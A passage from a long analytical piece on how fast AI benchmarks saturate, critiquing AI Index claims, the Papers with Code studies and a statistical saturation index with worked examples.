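| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 18.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 48.9 |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% | 67.3 |

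The two SWE-bench figures come from different versions of the test. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 real software problems for a model to fix. Stanford HAI gives 4.4% as the best score on SWE-bench at the end of 2023. The 71.7% is a score by OpenAI's o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human annotators filtered.

Scores can differ considerably between versions of SWE-bench. The December 2024 release of Gru, a coding agent, solved 48.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, another subset, and 57.0% of those in Verified. The 67-point gain therefore reflects both better models and a change of test. Progress must still have been rapid, since even a 15-point difference between versions would leave a gain of more than 50 points.

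The phrase "faster than ever" also requires a comparison with earlier benchmarks. The 2024 edition reported that scores on most benchmarks rise sharply soon after release and then more slowly, so large first-year gains would be expected on new benchmarks in 2024 or earlier. SQuAD 1.1 came out in 2016, and by the AI Index's own dating, models passed the human baseline on it in 2017. The 2025 edition gives a human baseline for two of the benchmarks in the table, and models passed it within a year only on GPQA Diamond.

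The same edition also includes a long-lived benchmark, ARC-AGI, a 2019 set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The top score rose from 20% in 2020 to only 33% in 2024, before o3 reached 75.7% at the end of that year. By then, the benchmark had been measuring the gap between models and their goal for five years.

The summary chart leaves out ARC-AGI. The AI Index team picks one benchmark for each task, and Stanford HAI says it added GPQA Diamond and MMMU "to showcase the progress of AI systems" on very difficult tasks. That is sensible for an annual overview, but benchmarks chosen to show progress tend to be ones where scores rise quickly, so their times from release to saturation are not representative of benchmarks in general.

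### 2026: saturated in months or in a few years?

The 2026 summary chart has 11 benchmarks. Eight were already in the 2025 chart: ImageNet, VQA, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0, MMLU, MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond and MMMU. The three additions are SWE-bench Verified; OSWorld, where an agent carries out tasks on a computer; and AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME has new problems every year, so it has no single release date.

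Models still scored below the human baseline on two of the 11 benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. The best OSWorld score was 66.3%, which is 92% of the human baseline of 72.35%.

Alongside its claim about saturation "in months", the chapter gives only one result, a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions). The top score rose from 8.8% in the 2025 edition to 38.3% in the 2026 edition.

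This is a poor example of saturation, because the best model still got more than 60% of the questions wrong after that gain. The benchmark's creators had speculated that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, so progress was slower than they thought possible. The starting score was low partly because they tried each question on the leading models of the time and rejected any that a model could answer. Later models with different strengths were therefore likely to gain some points quickly.

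#### How 77% became nearly 100%

Stanford HAI also writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. But the same chapter's timeline of model releases lists scores of about 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top score on the leaderboard the chapter uses was 76.8% in February 2026.

The higher figure makes sense if it is a percentage of the human baseline. Stanford HAI does not state that baseline, but it must be above 77.2%, because the chapter reports that models score below it. If "close to 100%" means at least 95%, the baseline is at most 77.2 / 0.95, or about 81%. A baseline between 77% and 81% would explain the 2025 figure.

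It does not explain the 2024 figure. With a baseline in that range, 60% on the AI Index scale corresponds to a raw score of 46% to 49%. The previous edition gave 71.7% as the best score for 2024. For 71.7% to be 60% of the baseline, the baseline would have to be 119.5%, which is impossible.

The 2026 chart must therefore start from a lower score than the one in the 2025 edition. This may be because the team changed which results it counted. Its 2026 leaderboard chart included only models run with the same agent program, to make the comparison fairer. If the chart had started from 71.7%, the scaled score would have risen by about seven points in 2025 instead of about 40.

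The chapter explains the scaling one paragraph earlier, but the sentence about SWE-bench Verified doesn't mention it, so readers can easily mistake the percentages for test scores. The Decoder reported in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) that performance on the benchmark "jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent". A reader would naturally conclude that models could fix almost every problem in the test, when they still failed on nearly a quarter.

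#### Checking the two statements

The chapter's other estimate, "only a few years", is older, since the 2025 edition has almost the same sentence. The 2026 chapter defines saturation as scores too high for a test to distinguish between models. Several of the chapter's benchmarks whose scores rose fastest can be checked against that definition.

- **ARC-AGI-2**, the successor to ARC-AGI, came out in 2025, and the top score was 84.6% by February 2026. This is the best support for "months", but the 15 leading results ranged from 38.5% to 84.6%, so the test still distinguished between models very well.
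- **Cybench**, a set of 40 hacking tasks, went from 15% in 2024 to 93% in the 2026 edition. It was close to saturation, after somewhere between one and two years.
- **GPQA Diamond** took about a year to pass the human baseline of 81.2%. The best score then rose from 87.7% to 93% over the following year, so the test was still registering some progress.
- **MathArena** scores rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. But MathArena takes its problems from newly held competitions, so these scores don't trace the life of one fixed test.

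None of these is a fixed test that saturated less than a year after release. "One to two years" would describe the fastest cases, and "a few years" fairly describes many others. The chapter's claim about months goes further than its data.

### What yearly scores can show about intervals

The AI Index editions contain enough dates to estimate how long some benchmarks took to go from release to saturation under the human-baseline rule. The table uses release years from the AI Index where possible, and the publication year given earlier for SQuAD 1.1.

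| Benchmark | Released | First above the human baseline | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | 6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2017 | 1 |
| VQA | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| aNLI | 2019 | 2021 | 2 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 2024 at the latest | 4 at most |
| MATH | 2021 | 2024 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |
| MMMU, medium expert | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |

ImageNet lasted longest. The summary chart measures its interval using top-5 accuracy, an easier standard that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among a model's five best guesses. Researchers could still use top-1 accuracy, where only the first guess counts, to measure progress for years after 2015.

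The intervals for the other seven benchmarks range from one to four years, with no clear trend. Models reached the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1, released in 2016, as quickly as on GPQA Diamond, released in 2023. The AI Index data are therefore consistent with benchmarks lasting a few years since the mid-2010s, but they don't show that benchmark lifespans have continued to shrink.

In any case, yearly scores, like Our World in Data's values, are too coarse to reliably show a modest change, such as a fall from two years to one. OpenAI announced o3, the first model above the GPQA baseline, on 20 December 2024. If it had waited two more weeks, the difference for GPQA Diamond would have been two years instead of one.

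Benchmarks released in the same year can also last for very different lengths of time. SuperGLUE, aNLI, ARC-AGI and RLBench all date from 2019. Models beat people on SuperGLUE and aNLI in 2021, but ARC-AGI scores were still low in early 2024. On the standard subset of RLBench, which tests robot manipulation in simulation, the record was still rising in the 2026 edition, when it reached 89.4%. Replacing a couple of these benchmarks with others from the same year could change the average more than several years of faster progress would.

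A better estimate would use every benchmark the AI Index has ever followed, including those it dropped and those that models have not yet saturated. Stanford HAI already uses a suitable method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to study how quickly inventions spread by measuring the time from a patent's publication to its first citation. The estimator includes patents that nobody has cited yet, for as long as they have been observed. It would work equally well for the time from a benchmark's release to the first score above a stated human baseline.

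## Leaderboard records in bulk: the Papers with Code studies

The AI Index team picks the benchmarks it reports on, whereas Ott and colleagues analysed every image and language benchmark in Papers with Code, one of the Index's sources. They found that many benchmarks had quickly approached saturation or stagnation, and wrote that this was "especially marked in the recent past". Their 3,765 benchmarks are by far the largest collection behind the claim. But Ott and colleagues mostly measured the shape of each benchmark's progress, not how long it took.

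### What Papers with Code was and what survives of it

Papers with Code linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked their results on leaderboards. According to *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), software extracted some results from preprints, and several thousand contributors added others by hand. The contributors used more than 800 names for performance metrics, including over 60 variants of a single metric in some cases.

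Blagec, Ott and colleagues cleaned up this material to build a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items such as models, datasets and papers. Two experts spent several months sorting the tasks into a hierarchy and merging metric names. One version has 26,495 results from 7,649 papers published between 2000 and August 2021. The results cover 3,633 benchmark datasets, or about seven results per dataset. Ott and colleagues used a later version for their published study.

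According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), Meta bought the Papers with Code site in 2019 and closed it on 24–25 July 2025, and 9,327 leaderboards were lost. Codesota may be biased because it promotes its own site as the successor, but the online course provider Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025. The old address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

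The underlying data are still available. Papers with Code had offered its database for download, including the evaluation tables of leaderboard results. Coursera reports that the copy on GitHub remains public and was last updated on 8 September 2025. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* also has the evaluation tables. A researcher could therefore extend the published study, whose data end in July 2022, by up to three years.

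Extending it to the present would be harder. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that an engineer at Hugging Face launched a new site under the old name in May 2026 and that it had about 3,000 results after a week. Niels said in an online discussion that AI agents read the papers and that one person was checking the results for the time being.

A collection based on papers would also miss more results today than in 2022. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) find that developers now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and company blog posts, where they highlight results on benchmarks they choose. The new site accepts blog posts, but someone still has to submit them.

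### Why the study has two sets of numbers

An early version of the study covered 1,688 benchmarks across 406 tasks, and the published paper by Ott and colleagues covered 3,765 across 947. An Oxford research group's page for the published paper still gives the smaller benchmark count.

The main reason for the change is that Ott and colleagues downloaded the data again. The early version used a download from 16 June 2021, and the published paper used one from 30 July 2022. The published paper still describes its data as running from 2008 to mid-2021, probably a leftover from the earlier text, since it gives mid-2022 as the cut-off elsewhere.

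Thirteen months of new research can hardly explain why the number of benchmarks more than doubled, because most of the added benchmarks date from before 2020. Many were probably entered late by contributors or sorted differently by the researchers. Late entries leave the most recent years in any download incomplete, which matters when measuring how quickly benchmarks saturate.

Only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks (51%) have results from three or more dates, and the rest have too few to show a trend. Use was also uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. For image datasets, the figure was 21%. Any intervals calculated from this collection will therefore mostly describe popular benchmarks.

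### Relative improvement and a moving maximum

Ott and colleagues lacked reliable human baselines and ceilings for most benchmarks, so they scaled each benchmark by its own results. The relative improvement from one record to the next is

*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*)

*R*ᵢ is the new record and *R*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous one. *A*, the anchor, is the first reported result, and *M*, the maximum, is the last record. Each value of *r* is one record's share of the total gain, and the shares add up to 1. For metrics such as error rates, where lower is better, the researchers reversed the scores first.

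The table below applies the formula to an invented benchmark twice, once with data up to the end of 2018 and once with data up to the end of 2020.

| Date | Record (%) | *r*, data to 2018 | *r*, data to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 50 | – | – |
| July 2016 | 60 | 10 / 20 = 0.50 | 10 / 40 = 0.25 |
| January 2017 | 66 | 6 / 20 = 0.30 | 6 / 40 = 0.15 |
| January 2018 | 70 | 4 / 20 = 0.20 | 4 / 40 = 0.10 |
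| January 2020 | 90 | – | 20 / 40 = 0.50 |

In the data up to 2018, the benchmark seems to be levelling off, since it made 80% of its total gain in the first 12 months. The January 2020 record doubles the total gain, which raises the time to 80% of the gain to 48 months, even though the scores from the first two years are the same.

This happens because *M* is only the highest score so far. A series that runs from 50 to 70 has the same values of *r* whether the practical ceiling is 71 or 100, and whether humans score 60 or 95. An *r* of 0.50 can also mean a gain of half a point on one benchmark and 30 points on another.

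The moving maximum also makes new benchmarks look fast because they have had less time, as in the AI Index's list of dropped tests. In data that end in July 2022, the interval can be at most 30 months for a benchmark with a first result in January 2020, but it can be ten years for one that started in 2012.

### Three shapes of progress

Ott and colleagues then grouped trajectories by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least one year. That left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the collection. Trajectories outnumber benchmarks because researchers report several metrics for some benchmarks.

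The researchers formed the groups using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar patterns close together. The shapes resembled three examples they had picked beforehand. ImageNet scores grew continuously. Scores on UCF101, a test of recognising human actions in video, rose early and then flattened. Scores on PROTEINS, a dataset for predicting what proteins do, stayed nearly flat before jumping.

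| Shape | Early version | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 133 (46%) | 460 (43%) |
| Early flattening | 101 (35%) | 378 (35%) |
| Flat, then a jump | 58 (20%) | 241 (22%) |
| All trajectories | 292 | 1,079 |

The proportions hardly changed between the two versions, although the number of trajectories more than tripled. Early flattening was common in both versions, but it was not the most common shape in either. The table does not support The Decoder's report, based on the early version, that a majority of benchmarks quickly reached stagnation or saturation. The early-flattening group also includes benchmarks that stagnated below their ceilings.

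The groups also contain no information about duration, because of how the researchers prepared the curves:

1. They turned each trajectory into a daily series, carrying every record forward until the next one.
2. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.
3. They stretched or compressed each series to a common length of 1,200 points.

After the third step, a trajectory of 14 months has as many points as one of ten years. If both made 90% of their gain in the first fifth of the series, their curves would look the same, although the first took less than three months to make that gain and the second took two years. When Ott and colleagues write that scores in the early-flattening group came close to their maximum "very soon", they mean soon relative to the length of the series.

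Requiring at least a year of data also excludes the benchmarks that would best support a claim of very fast saturation. For example, a benchmark whose records all came within ten months of its first result is not in any of the groups.

### A yearly map of benchmark life cycles

A second analysis in the paper, the life-cycle map, does keep track of dates. It places each benchmark in one of four classes every year:

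- new, in the year of its first result
- setting records, if it is established and has at least one new record that year
- no new record, if it is established but has only lower results or none at all
- disbanded, from the year in which results stop for good.

The map leaves out benchmarks with fewer than three results, as well as tasks that have only one benchmark.

The invented reading test from the first section would count as new in 2018, as having new records from 2019 to 2023, and, if nobody reported another result, as disbanded from 2024. The map would not show that models had passed the human baseline in November 2019, or that the leading models had become indistinguishable in February 2022.

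Like the yearly scores in the AI Index, the map is too coarse for short-lived benchmarks. Because each benchmark can have only one class a year, *The waves of progress in AI* (Ott, 2022) counts it as active only from the year after its first result. A benchmark that appeared in January and had its last record in November would go straight from new to disbanded.

The map shows a rapid increase in new language benchmarks from 2015 to 2018 and many more in 2018 and 2019. Fewer appeared in 2020, mostly for reasoning and inference. The first wave of image benchmarks came around 2013, and models were still setting records in older tasks such as image classification well into 2021.

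Very few benchmarks in either field were disbanded before 2020. The number was highest in 2021, but Ott and colleagues warn that it is probably inflated because of where the data end. A benchmark looks disbanded if its next result came after the data were downloaded.

### Was quick saturation more common in recent years?

Language benchmarks provide the best support for the phrase "especially marked in the recent past". From 2019 on, many of them had no new records or no results at all. In the early version of the study, 2020 was the first year when language benchmarks without a new record outnumbered those with one. Large relative improvements had clustered around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language systems may have improved sharply then, while the benchmarks still had room for higher scores.

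For images, by contrast, Ott and colleagues found trajectories too varied for a simple account of progress. The evidence for recent, rapid saturation therefore comes mostly from the same field as the steep curves in the *Dynabench* chart. In their introduction, Ott and colleagues also cite Kiela and colleagues for the statement that many new benchmarks had quickly approached saturation, so the two papers are not fully independent sources for it.

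The number of benchmarks without new records can grow because old benchmarks accumulate, even if benchmarks last as long as they used to. Suppose every benchmark gets new records in its first three calendar years and none afterwards, but people keep reporting results on it. Suppose also that researchers release 10 benchmarks in 2013, 20 in 2014, 40 in 2015 and 80 every year from 2016.

| Year | Benchmarks with a new record | Benchmarks without one |
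|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 140 | 10 |
| 2018 | 240 | 70 |
| 2020 | 240 | 230 |
| 2021 | 240 | 310 |

Even if every benchmark lasted exactly three years, benchmarks without a new record could outnumber the others for the first time in 2021, provided that the number of new benchmarks had risen and then levelled off. Ott and colleagues found that growth slowed after 2018. If contributors entered recent records late, even more benchmarks would appear to have no new record.

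A proper test would compare benchmarks from different years at the same age. If, for example, 20% of those from 2014 and 50% of those from 2018 had flattened within two years of their first result, that would be good evidence of faster saturation or stagnation. The paper gives the three shapes only for all years together, so it does not establish the statement about the recent past, though the statement may be true.

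### How missing records change an interval

Papers with Code did not have every result, and Ott and colleagues tried to estimate how many record-setting papers it had missed. They randomly chose ten language datasets and ten image datasets. The papers introducing these datasets and all the papers citing them totaled 7,595. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers and found that 14 (3.84%) contained results that were records at the time.

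At that rate, about 291 papers in the full set would have records. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, so it covered about one third (95 / 291).

This estimate is rough because it depends on only 14 papers. The researchers chose the sample size for a margin of error of 5%, which is larger than the 3.84% they found. A 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365 runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, so the true coverage could be from about 20% to 54%.

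Missing records can lengthen or shorten an interval, depending on the rule. In the invented reading test from the first section, models set eight records, counting the first score. Suppose Papers with Code had only three of them: 68% in July 2018, 91% in October 2020 and 93% in June 2021.

| End-point rule | All eight records | Three records, from first known result | Three records, from true release date |
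|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline (85%) | 22 months | 27 months | 33 months |
| Last record | 68 months | 35 months | 41 months |

The interval gets longer under the human-baseline rule because the first score above 85% is missing and the next known one came 11 months later. It gets shorter under the last-record rule because the final two records are missing. If the count starts from the first known result, both intervals lose six months because the earliest result is missing.

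The size of the delay depends on how often new records appear. If each record has an independent one-in-three chance of being in the database, the first record above the human baseline to be listed is, on average, the third one set. The measured interval would then be four months too long if a new record appeared every two months, and a year too long if one appeared every six months. In practice the delay may be shorter, because the database may include an earlier result that beat the baseline without setting a record.

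If records were missing equally across all benchmarks, the gaps would distort single intervals more than the overall trend. But Ott and colleagues cite another analysis that found some bias towards recent work in Papers with Code, although it also found that coverage was good and that most omitted papers had few citations. If more records are missing for older benchmarks, the human-baseline rule will overstate their intervals when counting from the release date, and part of any apparent shortening over time will come from the missing records.

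### Who sets the records

Records also depend on who is working on a benchmark. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) examined about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code, or around 80 per benchmark, compared with about seven per dataset in the Vienna knowledge graph. They linked researchers and institutions into communities and examined which communities improved the state of the art.

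Communities were more likely to set a record if they combined several institutions, included both universities and companies, and kept working on the benchmark over time. In their summary of the study, Ott and colleagues add that most of the leading communities brought together American or Asian universities and large technology companies.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues measured who was behind the jumps, not how long benchmarks took to saturate. But if persistent, well-connected groups set most of the records, a benchmark's time to saturation depends partly on when such groups take it up and how long they keep working on it. Two equally hard tests released on the same day could last very different times because only one attracted a large company. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results do not extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected.

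The European Commission's *AI research* (2021) adds in its summary of the study that very quick progress can be a sign of overfitting, where researchers adapt their systems to the benchmark in ways that may not help with real problems. In that case, a short interval reflects the effort put into one test much more than how fast AI was improving.

Each new record also tends to improve on the last by a smaller amount. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) models this with a power law, in which improvements shrink quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The model predicted future records better than assuming there would be none. The study found that benchmarks were not yet saturated and that sudden large improvements were possible but relatively unlikely.

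This weakens the case for the last-record rule. If tiny improvements continue for years, the rule will give a long interval for a test that stopped being useful much earlier. Sudden jumps also matter, since 22% of the trajectories in the published Vienna study were flat before they rose sharply.

### Deriving intervals from the public data

Ott and colleagues put their data on Zenodo, a public archive for research files, and their code on GitHub. The supplementary files include the series of records for each benchmark and the shape group of each trajectory. A reader could calculate intervals from these files as follows.

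1. Start from the records of individual benchmarks. The files behind the maps of relative improvement are less suitable, because the researchers combined results for the same task and month and kept only the highest value.
2. Choose one metric for each benchmark. Otherwise a benchmark with three metrics would count three times.
3. Use the date on which the paper or result was published. The knowledge graph also contains creation dates, which only show when an entry was added to the database. The release date of the benchmark itself may have to come from its own paper.
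4. Apply an end-point rule. For the last-record rule, subtract the start date from the date of the final record. For a fixed share of the total gain, add up the values of *r* until they reach the chosen share, such as 0.8. The human-baseline rule requires looking up each baseline by hand, and the no-reliable-difference rule also needs the scores below the record and the number of test items.
5. Cut off every series at the same age before calculating *M*, then compare benchmarks by release year.
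6. Search the literature for missing records, at least around the dates that decide the interval.

The fifth step corrects for the shorter history of new benchmarks by counting only each benchmark's first three years. With this cut-off, the benchmark in the relative-improvement table reaches 80% of its gain after 12 months, whether the reader downloads the data in 2019 or in 2021. But the calculation ignores the large jump in the fourth year, so it measures how quickly scores rise early on, not whether the benchmark is saturated.

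A three-year cut-off also excludes newer benchmarks. In the July 2022 data, a benchmark's first result must date from July 2019 or earlier, which rules out most of the benchmarks that Contextual AI added in 2023. The archived tables from 2025 would move that limit to about July 2022, which is still too early to include GPQA, MMMU and SWE-bench.

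## Statistical tests of whether the leading models can still be told apart

Record scores show when the best model improved, but not whether a benchmark can still rank the best models. Akhtar and colleagues examined this for 60 language benchmarks in a study posted in February 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

The researchers define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, regardless of human performance. They wanted a measure that anyone could recalculate from a single snapshot of a leaderboard, so their index needs only the top scores and the number of test items.

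### How the index works

1. Take the five best scores on the leaderboard. Most leaderboards in the study had results for five to seven recent, strong models, so a longer list would often have brought in outdated ones.
2. Replace the number of test items, *n*, with an "effective" number, √*n*.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move that gap:

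   SE = √[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/√*n* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/√*n* ]

4. Divide the gap by the standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when all five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five levels and count a benchmark as saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher. The last column of the table below converts their cut-offs into values of *R*.

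| Level | Index | Gap in standard errors (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Below 0.01 | Above 2.15 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Very high | 0.9 or more | 0.32 or less |

The number of items in a test strongly affects whether the leading models can be told apart. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on both a 100-item test and a 10,000-item test.

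| | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 10 | 100 |
| Standard error of the gap | 14.5 points | 4.6 points |
| *R* for a gap of 4 points | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Index | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Level | Very high | Moderate |
| Ordinary 95% margin | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

The 100-question test counts as saturated and the 10,000-question test does not, although the models and their percentage scores are the same. This is reasonable, because a gap of four questions out of 100 could easily be luck, while a gap of 400 out of 10,000 could not.

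### What the square root does

The last row of the table uses the ordinary margin from the first section, which is based on the full number of items. By that margin, the gap on the large test is more than four times what chance would explain. The index still gives the test a score of 0.47, nearly halfway to full saturation, because it treats 10,000 items as 100.

Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items because their tests ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If they had used the full number of items, the largest tests would have had tiny standard errors and almost no chance of counting as saturated. The square root is a compromise and does not estimate how much information a test contains.

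It also means that the index indicates saturation sooner than an ordinary significance test would, except on small benchmarks. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.6 of the study's standard errors, or 0.6 × *n*^¼ ordinary ones, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 once a benchmark has more than about 116 items. For example, the top five models on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark listed with 1,000 items, were 3.9 points apart. The ordinary margin is about 2.7 points, so the best model was reliably better than the fifth, yet the index is 0.77, which is classed as high saturation.

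Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with other settings to check how much their choices mattered. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the original index and one using the full number of items. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed at the same level, and the researchers report that most moves were to a neighbouring level. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, moved further, from very high to low. Its five best scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92 using the square root of 500 and 0.14 using the full 500.

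Using the full number makes every standard error smaller and so lowers every index. The share of benchmarks that count as saturated can only stay the same or fall. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by how close the leading models' scores are than for stating what fraction of benchmarks are saturated.

### The missing ceiling

The formula tests only the first of the two conditions. It uses the highest score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whatever its score. A benchmark on which five models all score about 40% can get the same index as one on which they all score 95%.

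LiveBench's developers regularly update its questions. The five best models scored within 1.09 points of each other, at around 79%, and the index is 0.99. The researchers place LiveBench in their "very high saturation" level, even though they describe these close scores as probable stagnation.

GPQA Diamond is a similar case. The study lists Grok 4 first at 87.7% and GLM 4.6 fifth at 82.9%. The listed scores and test size give a saturation index of about 0.80. The 2026 AI Index reports a best score of 93%, so models could still gain at least five points when the 0.80 index already indicated saturation.

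Faulty scoring can also hold scores down. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis that found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. Models with similar scores on such a test might already be at the highest achievable score, well below 100%, and readers couldn't tell from the leaderboard.

### Which benchmarks the study covers

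The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They also searched 186 highly cited papers and found only two more.

A benchmark from the developers' reports stayed in the sample only if it appeared in at least five of them. It also had to be text-only, with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. The researchers then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 include old tests such as GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 and recent ones such as Humanity's Last Exam. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's release date, top five scores and other properties.

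These rules tend to exclude short-lived benchmarks, because a test that models mastered within months and developers then dropped would rarely have reached five reports. Many leaderboards also lack newly released models, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, so the five best scores on an older benchmark may come from models that are no longer the best.

### Nearly half saturated, with a weak link to age

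The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%), and 0.9 or higher for 14 of those. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, with a share of 54.5% among those over 60 months old compared with 42.9% among those up to 24 months old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest.

The study's abstract says that saturation rates increase with age, but the text describes the trend as modest and not statistically significant. The groups are small. The figure of 54.5% for older benchmarks must mean 12 out of 22, the only count that also fits a chart in Akhtar and colleagues' conference copy, which divides the 60 benchmarks into four age groups of 15. If three of those 12 had been just below the cut-off, the older benchmarks would have had a lower saturation rate than the newer ones.

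The researchers also fitted a regression model, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, with saturation higher on older benchmarks and lower on those with more items. The effect of size is partly built in, because the formula for the index includes the number of items, so a larger test with the same scores always gets a lower index. The effect of age does not have this problem, but the regression estimates the effects of many properties from only 60 benchmarks.

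Age largely explained several other differences. For instance, English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks with more citations had a higher index, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age.

Keeping the test data hidden made no measurable difference, but the evidence is thin because few benchmarks in the sample have hidden data. Akhtar and colleagues report eight in the conference copy, but their latest version gives eight in its description of the sample and four in its results. If there are only four, one benchmark changes the group's share by 25 percentage points.

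Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. The researchers give ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that have remained unsaturated for years. They caution that age may still explain part of the difference, since the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample are older.

### What one snapshot can say about intervals

Most of the study's hypotheses are about which benchmarks "saturate faster", but a single snapshot can only set limits on how long each one took. GPQA Diamond came out in November 2023, so if its index was about 0.80 at the end of 2025, it took at most about two years to saturate by this rule. The limit for MATH-500 is much looser, at nearly five years, because the study dates it from March 2021, when the full MATH benchmark appeared.

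An unsaturated benchmark's age is a minimum for its time to saturation only if the benchmark was never saturated before. It may have been, because a new model can pull ahead of a group of closely scored models and bring the index back down. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended with a technical breakthrough. The index would have been high during the stagnation and low just after the breakthrough.

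#### Why older benchmarks should be more saturated anyway

Older benchmarks would be more saturated even if the time to saturation had not changed, because models have had longer to improve on them. The link between age and saturation therefore doesn't support the claim that benchmarks now saturate sooner.

The table below compares two invented cases at the end of 2025. In the first, benchmarks saturate at the same rate whatever year they were released, with 20% saturated after one year, 50% after three and 80% after six. In the second, newer benchmarks saturate faster. After one year, 5% of those from 2019 were saturated, compared with 45% of those from 2024.

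| Released at the end of | Age | Saturated, if lifetimes never changed | Saturated, if lifetimes became shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 years | 80% | 55% |
| 2022 | 3 years | 50% | 50% |
| 2024 | 1 year | 20% | 45% |

The share of benchmarks that are saturated rises with age whether or not the time to saturation is shortening, so the rise is not evidence of shortening. If anything, shortening makes the rise smaller, because more of the youngest benchmarks are already saturated.

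The rise that Akhtar and colleagues found is small, and their percentages look more like those in the right-hand column than those in the column beside it. Shorter benchmark lifetimes might explain this, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The groups are small, so chance could have flattened the trend. Old benchmarks could enter the sample through developers' reports only if developers were still reporting them after 2021, so some that saturated early and disappeared are probably missing. And if newer benchmarks tend to have fewer items, the formula gives them a higher index for that reason alone.

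A single snapshot cannot separate these explanations, because benchmarks of the same age also share a release date. With data only from 2025, nobody can compare a 2019 benchmark and a 2024 benchmark when each was one year old.

#### What repeated snapshots would add

Repeating the calculation over time would solve that problem. The index has the following values as models set new records on the invented reading test from the first section, which has 1,000 questions and a release date of January 2018.

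| Date | Months since release | Gap (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 6 | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| March 2019 | 14 | 9.0 | 0.49 |
| November 2019 | 22 | 7.0 | 0.58 |
| October 2020 | 33 | 5.0 | 0.68 |
| June 2021 | 41 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| February 2022 | 49 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| September 2023 | 68 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

A single snapshot in December 2022 would show only that the test had saturated within its first 59 months. Snapshots every January would narrow this to between 36 and 48 months, because the index was 0.68 in January 2021 and 0.83 a year later. The full series puts saturation at 41 months, eight months earlier than the ordinary margin did for the same scores.

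With such a series for many benchmarks, researchers could compare benchmarks released in different years at the same age, and use survival methods to include those not yet saturated. They would need a rule for benchmarks whose index goes back down, such as requiring the index to stay above 0.7 for six months.

If old leaderboards recorded when each score was added, researchers could reconstruct the top five models at earlier dates instead of waiting years for new data. Akhtar and colleagues list continuous leaderboard data as future work, and their slides propose an index that tracks saturation live. They expect the quality of leaderboards to be the main obstacle.

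### Which benchmarks developers report

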